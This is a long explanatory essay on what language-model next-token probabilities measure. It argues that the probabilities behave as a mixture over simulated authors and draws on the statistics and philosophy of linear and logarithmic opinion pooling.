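# Language model probabilities as mixtures over simulated authors

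## What a language model's probabilities are probabilities of

A language model is a computer program that takes the opening of a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next word. To write, it picks one of these words, adds it to the passage and repeats the process. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all produce their replies this way. Engineers build the program by fitting it to an enormous collection of human writing, so its probabilities initially reflect what people tend to write.

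A language model learns from millions of writers who disagree with one another, so its probability for an answer may describe how a range of possible writers would reply, rather than a single belief. A simulated author is one of these possible writers, whose likely next words the model predicts. The term does not imply that a person exists in the model. Someone who asks a factual question and sees a high probability on one answer, however, will probably read it as the model's confidence in that answer.

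### Tokens and pretraining

A language model assigns probabilities to tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Common words are usually single tokens, while rarer ones take several. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, found that some models have a single token for "heads" but need two for "tails", so comparing the two words requires first multiplying the probabilities of the two pieces of "tails".

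At each step, the model outputs a next-token distribution, which gives every token in the vocabulary a probability based on the text so far. These probabilities add up to 1. Some companies let customers see part of the distribution. *Certain but not Probable?* (Toney-Wails and Wails, 2025) reports that OpenAI and DeepSeek return the twenty most likely tokens with their "logprobs", the natural logarithms of their probabilities. A logprob of −0.478, for example, is a probability of 0.62. Multiplying the next-token probabilities along a passage gives the probability of the whole passage, whether it is a sentence or a book.

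What these numbers estimate follows from how engineers fit them. In pretraining, the model processes passages from the collection, and at every position a loss function penalises it according to the probability it gave to the token that actually came next:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(w_t \mid w_1 \dots w_{t-1})$$

This is the cross-entropy loss, where θ stands for the model's adjustable internal values, w_t for the token at position t and N for the number of positions. Suppose that an opening about the colour of the sky continues with "blue" in seven texts out of ten and with "grey" in the other three. A model that gives "blue" 0.99 and "grey" 0.01 has an average loss of about 1.39, mostly because it gives "grey" so little probability. Splitting the probability evenly brings the loss down to 0.69, and giving 0.7 and 0.3 brings it to 0.61, the lowest value possible.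 The loss is smallest when the probabilities equal the frequencies in the text, whatever the actual colour of the sky.

The lecture notes *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) define a language model as a distribution that weights strings of text by how likely they are to occur in a language. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) takes the ideal to be the probability distribution of a passage drawn at random from everything people have produced in the language, and concludes, "High probability therefore means typical, not correct". *When Is Next-Token Prediction Useful?* (2026) adds the complication that people choose their next word in light of facts, goals and beliefs that never appear on the page. The model has to predict without this information, and it receives only the one continuation that each writer happened to produce.

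### What post-training changes

A model that has only been through this stage is called a pretrained model, or base model. Given a question, it may answer it or add more questions, as in an exam paper. Post-training turns the model into an assistant, usually in two steps. Engineers first continue training with the same cross-entropy loss on a much smaller set of texts, each pairing an instruction with a helpful response. The model is now trained to match the frequencies of the people or programs that wrote the responses.

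The model is then trained by reinforcement learning. A scoring system, often one fitted to human preferences, rates complete responses, and training raises the probability of those that score well. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2026) points out that this reward applies to a single response, never to a distribution over responses. Training on the reward alone would push all the probability onto the highest-scoring response, so developers add a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained model, which preserves some of the original spread. The resulting probabilities are a compromise between the reward and the pretrained model, and there is no longer a body of text whose frequencies they should match.

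### Sentences, propositions and credences

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, between 0 and 1. A proposition is what a sentence claims, so different sentences can express the same one, as "It is raining" and "Il pleut" do. Someone with a credence of 0.7 that it will rain today is committed to a credence of 0.3 that it won't. The probabilities a language model assigns to the sentences "It is raining" and "It is not raining" need not sum to 1, because the model spreads probability over countless strings and each gets a tiny share. "Every triangle has three sides" deserves a credence of 1, but its probability as a string is low because people hardly ever write it. The distinction also matters outside language modelling. *What's this probability you're reporting?*, a forum post about forecasting, separates the chance terms inside a formal model, such as random shocks in a model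 of the economy, from the user's overall credence.

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, give a formula for what goes into the probability of a sentence:

$$P(s) = \sum_{m,\,g} P(s \mid m, g)\, P(g \mid m)\, P(m)$$

The string s expresses some message m, and g records whether the writer put the message into words grammatically. P(m) is the probability that somebody expresses the message, and it can be high or low whether or not the message is true. "He went to the store" is more probable than "Cordelia went to the store", even if Cordelia did go, because people more often write about some man than about a person named Cordelia. Hu and colleagues, who were studying grammar, tested this account's predictions on 280,000 pairs of English and Chinese sentences, and the results supported them.

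Facts do affect P(m), though, because they influence what people mention. GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the grammatical "The moons emerge". Hu and colleagues attribute cases like this to the message, since people on Earth write about one moon. Sentence probabilities therefore carry a good deal of information about the world, mixed with information about what is worth saying and how people word it.

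Short answers have the same problem. The probability of "heads" after a question about a coin leaves out "Heads", "It landed on heads" and every other way to give the same answer. An analyst can group the possible outputs by meaning and add up the probabilities in each group, but Wagner and Abend ask which group "probably heads" belongs in. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) therefore treats this process as indirect measurement. The analyst chooses a prompt, observes a distribution over verbal responses, and must then infer probabilities for states of the world.

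### One coin, three numbers

Wagner and Abend argue that people interpret a model's output probability as any of three quantities: how often people write something, which answer is best to give, and how likely an event is. Their example is a coin that lands heads more often than tails. They don't specify the bias, so assume the probability of heads is 0.6.

A pretrained model should complete the sentence "I tossed the coin and it landed on" the way writers do, including their habits. According to *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails* (2024), over 80 per cent of the coin sequences that people make up begin with heads. If people write "heads" in that sentence 75 per cent of the time, a model that gives the word a probability of 0.75 is predicting the text correctly, even if the coin lands heads only 60 per cent of the time. Gupta and colleagues saw something close to this in several openly available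 models. They tried fifty phrasings of the toss, and every model favoured heads. When the prompt stated how often the coin landed heads, the pretrained models still gave heads a probability of roughly 60 to 80 per cent, whatever the stated figure. Their post-trained versions followed the stated figure somewhat better, mainly for coins that always land the same way. Example tosses in the prompt had more effect on the pretrained models. Three examples clearly improved their predictions, but even a hundred did not make them fully accurate.

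The probability the model gives the completion would equal the coin's bias if the training text contained only accurate reports by people who had seen the toss, but few texts are such reports. Wagner and Abend's other example is the banana, which models tend to describe as green, presumably because writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow.

If the prompt is instead "This coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time. Guess the next toss.", someone who always guesses heads will be right 60 per cent of the time. Someone who guesses heads only six times in ten will be right 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52 per cent of the time. The best answer is always heads, so a model trained to answer well should give "heads" a probability near 1. It should do the same for a coin with a bias of 0.9 or 0.51, so its output no longer reflects the size of the bias. Wagner and Abend make the same distinction with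 a sentence that begins "The keys to the cabinet". If "are" comes next in most texts, a model continuing the sentence should give "are" a probability equal to the share of texts in which it comes next. A model asked which word is most likely to follow should answer "are" every time.

The quantity left over is the 0.6 itself. Neither prompt yields it, except by luck. Wagner and Abend recommend asking for it outright, so that the model writes "about 60 per cent" in its reply. They call this second-order prediction, because the answer is a distribution over outcomes instead of one outcome. Aiming for accuracy no longer does any harm here, since the accurate answer to the question is the probability. (The tokens of "60 per cent" have next-token probabilities too, perhaps 0.95 in all, and that figure is obviously not the chance of heads.)

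Wagner and Abend first circulated their analysis in 2025, as a preprint about the three quantities and the studies that confuse them. In the 2026 version, a position paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), they keep the distinction, base a recommendation on it, and give a fuller account of the writer as an agent with beliefs and goals. The recommendation is stronger in the abstract that ICML lists, where they call second-order prediction "the only theoretically sound method", than in the preprint of May 2026, where they call it "a theoretically sound method". The milder wording is easier to defend, since in the same preprint they make an exception for a separate estimator trained to output probabilities.

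Wagner and Abend also make the larger claim that much of what researchers report as overconfidence is a category error. If a post-trained model's probabilities are those of a good answerer, they should exceed the chance that the answer is right. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated* (2025) starts from the opposite expectation, that when events are unequally likely a model should output probabilities in proportion, and finds that even the best models do not. Wagner and Abend have the better argument for prompts that ask for an answer. But *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated* also reports a finding that fits none of their three quantities. GPT-4o mini often picks whichever option the prompt lists first, regardless of the odds, and an option's position in a list has no bearing on how likely it is or whether it is the best thing to say.

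The coin-flip results of Toney-Wails and Wails are awkward for both sides. They told GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek model to flip a coin, and both gave "Heads" a probability of 1.0 to the precision reported. With the word "fair" added, the figures were 0.999 and 0.998. They drew only five samples per prompt, but every one came up heads. A strategy of always guessing the likelier side cannot explain this, because a fair coin has no likelier side. "Flip a coin" is also a request for a random draw rather than a guess, so a model that always returns heads has failed at the task. The 0.999 does not show that the model has a credence of 0.999 that fair coins land heads.

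Researchers still make that step, or one like it. *BayesBench* (2026) tells a model that it is predicting flips of a coin with unknown bias, allows only the replies A and B, and treats the probabilities of the two letters as the model's belief. On Wagner and Abend's account, such a prompt calls for a guess, and an ideal guesser's letters would show little more than which side it favoured. Real models are not ideal guessers, so their letter probabilities may well track the evidence to some degree, but how closely they do has to be tested by experiment, and the method takes it for granted.

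Token probabilities carry some information about truth. *When are likely answers right?* (2026) reports that, across the questions in a dataset, answers with higher probability are often more likely to be correct. But the relation is unreliable among different answers to the same question, and token probabilities would have to get that comparison right to be credences. The percentages a model writes in its answers are not clearly its credences either. Wagner and Abend concede that these are often poorly calibrated, meaning that answers given at 70 per cent are not right about 70 per cent of the time, although they do better than token probabilities. They attribute the poor calibration to limits in the model's knowledge and reasoning, which further training can improve. But a model also learned from human writing how people use phrases like "about 60 per cent", so one can ask whose estimate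 the written figure is, just as one can with the probability of a word.

The difficulty is clearest where people disagree. Wagner and Abend cite a 2022 survey of American adults in which roughly 80 per cent held that the Earth is round, 10 per cent held that it is flat, and the rest were unsure. A model that reproduced the survey would answer "flat" one time in ten, which is about right as a description of American adults but absurd as a credence about the Earth. The two are easy to tell apart here because the answer is well known, but for most questions worth putting to a model, the person asking doesn't know the answer. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.62 on a factual question, after all the ways of saying yes and no have been counted. That figure might reflect a population of writers in which 62 per cent are certain of yes and 38 per cent are certain of no, a population in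 which every writer is unsure, or something in the model that deserves to be called belief. The figure alone is not enough to distinguish these cases.

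## Why predicting text produces a mixture over authors

The best-known early statement of the idea that a language model imitates a range of possible writers is "Simulators", an essay by the pseudonymous writer Janus. The blog Astral Codex Ten dates it to September 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. Until then, people who worried about powerful AI had mostly sorted it into agents that pursue goals, genies that follow orders and oracles that answer questions. Janus argued that GPT, OpenAI's series of language models, was instead a simulator. It could produce the text of an agent or an oracle if the opening text called for one, much as the laws of physics govern a student taking an exam but are not what the exam tests.

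Andreas (2022) stated the idea more formally in *Language Models as Agent Models*. He considered how people write text and argued that a model trained on it can infer properties of the likely writer from the text so far, and use them to predict what comes next. He added that if the training text came from people with incompatible beliefs, we should not expect the model as a whole to hold a belief about any proposition. On his account, only the individual writers it models have beliefs.

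Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, used Janus's vocabulary to describe chat systems. They argue that such a system has a distribution over characters that narrows as the conversation goes on, rather than committing to one character at the start. They also deny that the underlying simulator has any beliefs of its own.

The most explicit current version comes from Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, who follow Andreas. They want programs that can stand in for human users when developers test a chatbot, and they argue that pretrained models do this better than post-trained ones because a pretrained model is a mixture over human speakers. (A related account, the persona selection model, applies the idea to chat assistants.)

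### From unlabelled text to a weighted average

Imagine a collection of documents by many authors, with no names attached. The best possible predictor of this collection gives each word the frequency with which it follows the text so far. To work out that frequency, take all the documents that begin with the same text, x. Each author a wrote some share of them, and continues x with the word w at some characteristic rate. Multiplying each author's share by that author's rate, and adding up, gives

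$$p(w \mid x) = \sum_a p(a \mid x)\, p(w \mid x, a)$$

The mixture weight p(a | x) is the probability that author a is writing, given the text so far, x. Kang and colleagues write the same formula with an integral over "author states", which cover a speaker's emotions, beliefs and goals.

Each new word changes the weights. Among the documents that continue with w, authors who often write w after x make up a larger share than before, and the rest make up a smaller one. Bayes' rule gives the exact amount:

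$$p(a \mid x, w) = \frac{p(a \mid x)\, p(w \mid x, a)}{p(w \mid x)}$$

The predictor is not given authors' names during training. But if it matches the frequencies in the text, its outputs behave as though it had assigned a probability to each possible author and updated those probabilities correctly.

Suppose someone has just asked a factual question, and the text so far could come from physicists, journalists or conspiracists, with the weights in the table.

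| Author | Weight | Chance of writing "yes" | Chance of writing the extra sentence | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicists | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.552 |
| Journalists | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.345 |
| Conspiracists | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.103 |

Of 1,000 such documents, physicists wrote 200, journalists 500 and conspiracists 300. The answer is "yes" in 190 of the physicists' documents, 400 of the journalists' and 30 of the conspiracists'. That makes 620 in total, so the best predictor gives "yes" a probability of 0.62.

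An extra sentence before the question can change the probability of "yes" even if it has nothing to do with the claim. One example is a complaint about calibrating a detector. Multiplying each author's weight by the chance that the author would write the sentence gives 0.016, 0.010 and 0.003. Dividing these by their sum, 0.029, gives the new weights, and the probability of "yes" rises to about 0.81. It rises only because the sentence makes it more likely that a physicist is writing. If the chances in the fourth column were reversed, so that conspiracists were the most likely to write the sentence, the same calculation would give about 0.34.

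A prefix can also change what each author would write. If the prefix reported a new measurement, physicists might answer "yes" less often, and the probabilities in the third column would change as well as the weights. Someone who sees only the output move from 0.62 to 0.81 can't tell whether the weights changed, those probabilities changed, or both.

The answer is evidence about the author. The conspiracists' weight falls from 0.30 to 0.05 if the text contains "yes" and rises to 0.71 if it contains "no". Whichever answer is sampled, the rest of the passage will tend to read like the writing of someone who would give it. Andreas illustrates this with a passage that begins by saying that rutabagas are sentient. Few writers believe this, but to continue the passage, a model must predict what else such a person would believe.

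Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person asks a chat system to think of an object, asks it yes-or-no questions, and finally asks what the object is. If the person then regenerates that last reply, the system will sometimes name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers, because it never chose one. This fits the mixture view, but any program that samples its replies and has nowhere to store a choice would do the same, whether or not it models authors. Shanahan and colleagues acknowledge that a system avoids the problem if it first writes down an object where the player can't see it.

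Kang and colleagues describe a similar effect in simulated people. A prompt that gives a few demographic traits fits a great many people, so two runs from the same prompt may produce people with inconsistent histories. Each run has picked out a different subset of the people who fit, so they don't count this as an error. To keep one person consistent across runs, an experimenter has to add each new detail to the prompt.

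Some evidence about an author is much stronger than the rest. *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)*, a forum post, describes a toy model with two candidate characters, one that is always friendly and one that pretends to be friendly until it says something unfriendly, after which it stops pretending. If the two start with equal weights and the pretender has a one-in-ten chance of revealing itself with each word, ten friendly words lower its weight only to about 0.26, while a single unfriendly word at any point raises it to 1. The post also distinguishes these weights from a researcher's own uncertainty about what the model will output. A researcher may be sure that the model will assign a probability of 0.62 to a certain next word, even when the weights that produce that probability are spread widely across authors.

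### What authors believe and what they write

The formula concerns what authors write, and Andreas gives an account of how beliefs lead to writing. He borrows it from the philosopher Michael Bratman's belief-desire-intention model of action. A person has beliefs about how the world is and desires about how it should be. From these the person forms an intention to communicate something, and then puts the intention into words:

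$$(B, D) \sim p_{\text{agent}}, \qquad I \sim p_{\text{intention}}(\cdot \mid B, D), \qquad U \sim p_{\text{utterance}}(\cdot \mid I)$$

Here B stands for beliefs, D for desires, I for intention and U for utterance, and ~ means "drawn from". Training text contains only the utterances. Andreas describes a language model as a smoothed version of their overall distribution, so an author's credence is two steps removed from anything the model is trained to match. Hu and colleagues' P(m), the probability that somebody expresses a given message, results from the first two steps, so it depends on people's purposes as well as their beliefs.

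Suppose every author holds a credence between 0.6 and 0.7 that the answer is yes, and each writes the likelier answer when limited to one word. They all write "yes", so a perfect predictor gives "yes" a probability of 1. If instead 65 per cent of the authors are certain of yes and the other 35 per cent are certain of no, the predictor gives "yes" a probability of 0.65. A linear opinion pool, which averages people's credences directly, would return roughly 0.65 for both populations. To infer the authors' credences from the model's output, we need to know how they turn a credence into a word.

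How writers' beliefs relate to what they write depends on the kind of writing. A weather forecaster states uncertainty as a number, such as "70 per cent", a barrister asserts her client's version whether or not she believes it, and a novelist's narrator may believe things that the novelist doesn't. Andreas admits that his account is simplified, because moods also affect what people write, and some text has no communicative intention behind it or comes from automated processes.

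### A perfect predictor that is too sure

Corielli (2026), in *The Need for an External Observer Formalizing the Sufficiency Gap*, studies what would still go wrong if a model matched its text perfectly. The paper is a companion to *When Is Next-Token Prediction Useful?*, and its text consists only of zeros and ones from two sources. One source alternates strictly between 0 and 1, while the other is a fair coin. Nothing in the text identifies the source, and from time to time one takes over from the other. If π is the weight on the alternating source, the probability that the next symbol continues the alternation is

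$$\pi \times 1 + (1 - \pi) \times \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + \pi)$$

Suppose the coin is generating the sequence and has produced 01010. If we ignore the switches and start with equal weights, the coin had a 1 in 16 chance of alternating four times in a row after the first symbol, while the alternating source was certain to. The weight π on the alternating source is therefore 16/17, or about 0.94, and the predictor gives the next 1 a probability of about 0.97, although the true probability is 0.5. Corielli proves that an ideal predictor is overconfident in this way whenever the coin is generating the sequence and π is above zero.

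A common fix for overconfident models is to raise the temperature, a setting that flattens the probabilities before the program samples from them. Doubling it turns 0.97 into 0.85, which is still too high if the source is a coin. If the source is the alternating one, the program now picks the wrong symbol 15 per cent of the time instead of 3 per cent.

Outside evidence works better, but it has to be reliable. Corielli adds a report that names the source and is right with probability γ. A report that names the coin makes the coin the more likely source only if γ is greater than π. If π is 0.94 and γ is 0.9, such a report lowers π only to 0.64 and the probability that the next digit is 1 to 0.82. The model must also have learned what such reports mean, and Corielli treats this as a separate requirement for documents that a chatbot retrieves from the web. Without outside evidence, the model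 can't detect the problem from its own probabilities, because the text 01010 is the same whichever source produced it.

Corielli calls this "false authority", but the predictor is overconfident only compared with someone who knows the source. On these assumptions, sixteen out of seventeen sequences that begin 01010 come from the alternating source. The figure of 0.97 is therefore right across all such sequences, and a person with the same evidence should give it too. When the sequence does come from the alternating source, the predictor is slightly underconfident. So the result doesn't show that the output is a bad credence about the next symbol. The result is more worrying for questions about the world, where the authors may share a mistake. A predictor can then be exactly right about how often they write something false, and more text by the same authors won't correct the mistake.

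### What the derivation assumes

Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their argument relies on idealisations. It assumes that training converges fully, so that the model's probabilities approach the frequencies in its training text, and that this text is representative, so that those frequencies approach the way people write in general.

No collection of text represents people in proportion to their numbers, because some people write far more than others. Suppose the weights in the table matched the numbers of physicists, journalists and conspiracists, but each conspiracist published three documents for every one published by anyone else. The conspiracists' weight would rise from 0.30 to 0.56, and the probability of "yes" would fall from 0.62 to about 0.43, even though nobody's beliefs had changed. A collection also contains nothing written after a certain date. Shanahan and colleagues consider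 a model trained before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup, which names France as the reigning champions. The model correctly predicts what a well-informed person would have written before the final.

It is hard to check whether training has converged, because researchers rarely know the true frequencies in natural text. For example, the preference for heads that Gupta and colleagues found may mean that the models learned the text imperfectly, or that they accurately learned how often people write "heads".

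The assumption that each document has one author is also doubtful. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) makes a similar assumption, that a single hidden context for each document determines its next-word probabilities. This fits a personal letter well enough, but not an interview or a forum thread. When a new person starts writing in a thread, evidence about the previous writer is only a weak guide to the new one, so the weights have to allow for a change of author, as they do for a change of source in Corielli's model. The formula still holds if "author" means whoever is writing the next word, but the weights may then never settle.

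After post-training, the argument from text frequencies no longer shows that the model's probabilities are a mixture over authors, though it may still be useful to describe them as one. Kang and colleagues point out that post-training gives the model a consistent voice, so the personality behind the text largely stops depending on the context.

### Whether the weights are more than notation

Even where the idealisations hold, the formula is very easy to satisfy. The three groups in the table produce 0.62, but so would countless other sets of authors, or a single author who says yes 62 per cent of the time. A mixture of authors can also exactly reproduce any language model's probabilities for whole documents, even if the model produces gibberish. One such mixture has an author for every possible document, who writes only that document and whose weight equals the document's probability under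 the model. The weights also obey Bayes' rule, because each new word rules out the authors whose documents continue differently.

Mathematicians have proved that if the order of the symbols in an endless sequence doesn't affect its probability, the sequence is a mixture of independent draws, like tosses of a coin whose bias was itself chosen at random. This follows from the symmetry, whatever process produced the sequence. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) uses this theorem to study models as mixtures over hidden tasks. Recovering a particular set of hidden variables takes further assumptions, and *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) investigates which ones would let next-word prediction determine those variables, up to differences the data can't reveal.

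Some researchers therefore avoid claiming that the model represents the mixture internally. *Improving Topic Modeling by Distilling Soft Labels from Language Models* (2026) uses a mixture over hidden concepts to explain why next-token probabilities carry information about a document's themes, without assuming that the model represents those concepts. *Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) uses a mixture over ways of solving a problem and treats the Bayes weights as a property of the ideal target, not of the network's internal circuits. Shanahan and colleagues take no position on whether the characters they describe are explicitly represented.

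Andreas goes further, arguing that models sometimes form partial internal representations of an author's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these representations cause the words that follow. Unlike the formula, this claim could turn out to be false. If a network infers a variable that acts like the weights, evidence about the author from one subject should change its answers on others by a predictable amount. Suppose that on a second, unrelated question the physicists, journalists and conspiracists write "yes" with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. The sentence about the detector should then raise the probability of "yes" from 0.49 to 0.69 on this question and from 0.62 to 0.81 on the first. With only three kinds of author, the weights have two free numbers, so a model's answers to two suitable questions would fix its answers to all the others. A model that had only learned which words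 go with which answers could change one answer without changing the other.

A researcher should also be able to find the variable inside the network and change the output by changing it. Andreas cites a 2017 experiment by Alec Radford and colleagues, who trained a network on the text of 82 million Amazon product reviews without their star ratings. They found one unit whose activity predicted with 92 per cent accuracy whether a film review was positive or negative. When they fixed the unit at a high or low value, the network wrote reviews with the matching sentiment. This is good evidence that predicting text can produce a hidden variable that affects the output. But whether a reviewer liked the product is fairly easy to tell from the wording, and the result doesn't show that a network tracks who is writing, or that it weights several candidates in the proportions Bayes' rule requires. Testing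 that requires text whose authors the researcher controls, such as the small artificial encyclopedia that Andreas built for the purpose.

The derivation also doesn't settle whether the model has a belief of its own. Andreas is right that a predictor of disagreeing authors doesn't need one. But authors' words depend partly on the state of the world, and Corielli's list of the hidden circumstances behind a text includes the facts as well as the speaker's beliefs and goals. Thousands of careful writers who have never met will give the same time for an eclipse. A network could predict them all more compactly by keeping one estimate of that time than by storing a separate opinion for each writer. That estimate would not be any single author's belief, and the mixture formula holds with or without it.

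## Linear opinion pools and who holds a pooled credence

Committees, governments and forecasters often need a single probability from several people who disagree. Statisticians and philosophers have studied how to produce one, under the name opinion pooling, since at least the 1960s. The weighted average in the mixture formula is one of the standard pooling rules, so results from this field show what a mixture over authors preserves and loses. Researchers have also long debated whose opinion a pooled probability is.

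### Two rules for combining opinions

Elkin and Pettigrew (2025), in *Opinion Pooling*, imagine three epidemiologists who are 20, 60 and 70 per cent sure that polio will be gone by 2030. The obvious way to combine their credences is to average them, which gives 0.5. If the third mostly works on other diseases, we might give her a weight of 1/5 and the others 2/5 each, and the result is 0.46. This is a linear opinion pool, which Elkin and Pettigrew trace back at least to a 1961 paper by Stone:

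$$P_{\text{lin}}(X) = \sum_i \lambda_i P_i(X)$$

Here P_i(X) is person i's credence in the proposition X, and the weights λ_i are at least 0 and add up to 1. The mixture over authors has the same form, but instead of credences it averages the authors' probabilities of writing a word.

The main alternative is the logarithmic or geometric pool, which multiplies probabilities. It starts from a list of possibilities, exactly one of which is true, and rescales the products so that they add up to 1:

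$$P_{\log}(s) = \frac{\prod_i P_i(s)^{\lambda_i}}{\sum_{s'} \prod_i P_i(s')^{\lambda_i}}$$

For the three epidemiologists with equal weights, this gives about 0.49. The two rules can give very different results when someone is nearly certain. If one person gives a claim 0.9 and another gives it 0.001, the linear pool with equal weights is about 0.45 and the logarithmic pool about 0.09. A single sceptic can bring the pooled credence close to zero under the logarithmic rule but not under the linear one.

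### What each rule preserves

Theorists compare pooling rules by listing properties, or axioms, that a good rule might have. Four of them matter for language models.

Marginalisation requires the pooled credence in a proposition to depend only on people's credences in that proposition. Elkin and Pettigrew show how the logarithmic pool violates this requirement. Two people each give a dry day a probability of 0.5, but one thinks that any rain will probably be light and the other that it will probably be heavy. The logarithmic pool gives a dry day a probability of about 0.515 if the list of possibilities separates light rain from heavy rain, and 0.5 if it doesn't. A linear pool gives 0.5 either way. With a linear pool, an analyst can therefore add up the probabilities of all the ways to say "yes" before or after averaging over authors and get the same result.

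Unanimity requires that if everyone has the same credence in a proposition, the pool has that credence too. Independence preservation requires that if everyone treats two propositions as independent, so that learning one would not change anyone's credence in the other, the pool does too. Agreement with learning, which the literature calls external Bayesianity, requires that updating people's credences on a fact and then pooling them gives the same result as pooling first and then updating the pool.

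| Property | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|
| Marginalisation | Yes | No |
| Unanimity | Yes, on each proposition | Only when people agree on everything |
| Independence preservation | No | For two events on their own, but not in general |
| Agreement with learning | Only if the weights change | Yes, with fixed weights |

The entries assume that no one person has all the weight. Elkin and Pettigrew report theorems that linear pools are the only rules with the first two properties. Pennock and Wellman (2013), in *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief*, cite a proof by Christian Genest that no rule combines marginalisation, unanimity and agreement with learning unless one person dictates the result. A committee therefore has to decide which property to give up, but a text predictor has no such choice because the frequencies it has to match are already a linear average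 over authors.

### Two authors and two claims

Suppose author 1 gives each of two claims, A and B, a probability of 0.9, and author 2 gives each of them 0.1. Both treat the claims as independent, so author 1 gives A and B together 0.81, and author 2 gives them 0.01. With equal weights, the linear pool gives each claim 0.5 and the two together

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.81 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.01 = 0.41$$

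If A and B were independent in the pool, their joint probability would be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Averaging has made them dependent, although each author treats them as independent.

Suppose everyone learns that A is true. Neither author changes their credence in B, so averaging their updated credences gives 0.5. Updating the pool gives 0.41 / 0.5 = 0.82. Albert Madansky proved in 1964 that, with fixed weights, the two methods agree only if one author has all the weight, the authors agree on the probability of A, or they agree on the probability of B given A.

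The conflict disappears if the weights change. A theorem of Howard Raiffa's from 1968, which Elkin and Pettigrew also report, gives the new weight on author 1:

$$\lambda' = \frac{\lambda P_1(A)}{\lambda P_1(A) + (1-\lambda) P_2(A)}$$

Author 1 expected A and author 2 did not, so author 1's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The pooled credence in B is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, the same as before. Bayes' rule updates the mixture weights in the same way when a new word appears.

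The same arithmetic describes text. Suppose each author writes 500 short documents that first affirm or deny A and then affirm or deny B, and that the authors affirm each claim at a rate equal to their credence. (Real authors rarely do, but the calculation needs only the rates.) Author 1 affirms A in 450 documents and author 2 in 50. Of those 500 documents, 405 by author 1 and 5 by author 2 also affirm B, which is 410 out of 500, or 0.82. Neither author treats A as evidence about B, so reading "A" changes the prediction for B only by making author 1 the likelier writer.

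If its weights follow Bayes' rule, the mixture is a single coherent credence about what someone will write. The logarithmic pool would do worse. It gives each of the four possible documents a probability of 0.25, so reading "A" leaves the probability of "B" at 0.5. Its average loss on these documents would be about 1.39, against 1.16 for the linear pool. The logarithmic pool preserves the authors' judgement of independence, but as a result it can't use the text to infer who is writing.

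Elkin and Gregory Wheeler nevertheless count the lost independence against linear pooling, arguing that it exposes a group to a sure loss. If the group accepts 41p as a fair price for a bet that pays £1 when A and B are both true, and also accepts 25p because its members all regard the claims as independent, a bookmaker can sell it the bet for 41p and buy it back for 25p. Pettigrew (2016), in *On the accuracy of group credences*, replies that the group has no reason to accept 25p. He describes a coin that lands heads on either 10 or 90 per cent of tosses, each equally likely. An observer who knows that the tosses are independent, in that they don't influence one another, should still raise the probability of a second head from 0.5 to 0.82 after seeing one, because the first is evidence about the coin. Pettigrew's reply seems right for text, where the unknown author corresponds to the unknown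 coin. The issue is less settled for committees, and in the later survey he and Elkin treat pooling's failure to preserve independence as more serious than its failure to agree with learning.

### Whose credence is it?

Neither author holds the pooled credence of 0.82, or the earlier 0.5. Author 1 would value a bet that pays £1 if A is true at 90p and author 2 would value it at 10p, so neither would think 50p was a fair price. If only individual authors can have beliefs, as Andreas argues of language models, then the pooled credence is nobody's belief, though somebody could still hold it. A reader who has no idea which author to trust might reasonably give A a probability of 0.5 without agreeing with either of them. When all the authors agree, each of them holds the pooled credence.

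Perhaps the authors hold the pooled credence as a group. People do speak of group opinions. Pettigrew gives the example of asking how likely the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee thinks a recession is. A list of each member's credence would not answer the question. He argues that the group's credence must be a linear pool of the members' credences. He judges a credence by its accuracy, meaning how close it is to 1 if the proposition is true and to 0 if it is false. If a group's credences aren't a linear pool, there is a linear pool that every member expects to be more accurate, and Pettigrew holds that a group can't sensibly adopt credences that all its members consider inferior.

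For example, the two authors can compare the pools by applying the quadratic score, a common measure that penalises a credence by the square of its distance from the truth, to the four combinations of A and B. Author 1 expects the linear pool to score 0.32 worse than author 1's own credences, and the logarithmic pool 0.42 worse. Author 2 expects the same. Both authors therefore consider the linear pool the better compromise, even though they disagree about both claims.

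This supports linear pooling as a summary of a group's opinions, but it doesn't show that the group has an opinion of its own. In *Aggregating agents with opinions about different propositions*, Pettigrew (2022) uses Christian List's distinction between aggregate attitudes, which summarise the members' attitudes, and corporate attitudes, which belong to a group that counts as an agent in its own right. A company whose board is liable for some harm may be such an agent. Elkin and Pettigrew discuss theories on which members share responsibility for a group's opinions because they have jointly committed themselves to a way of forming them. The people who wrote the training texts have made no such commitment. Most have never heard of one another, and many would object to being in the same group. The weights also shift with every word, so the group's makeup would change in the middle of a sentence.

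Even as a summary, the mixture goes further than Pettigrew allows. People in a group often have credences about different things. He says that a summary should include the opinions they have and any that follow from those, but not opinions they would have formed if they had considered further questions. A language model still gives a distribution when asked about something few of its authors discussed. On the mixture account, this distribution is a prediction of what they would write, which may be useful but doesn't report what they think.

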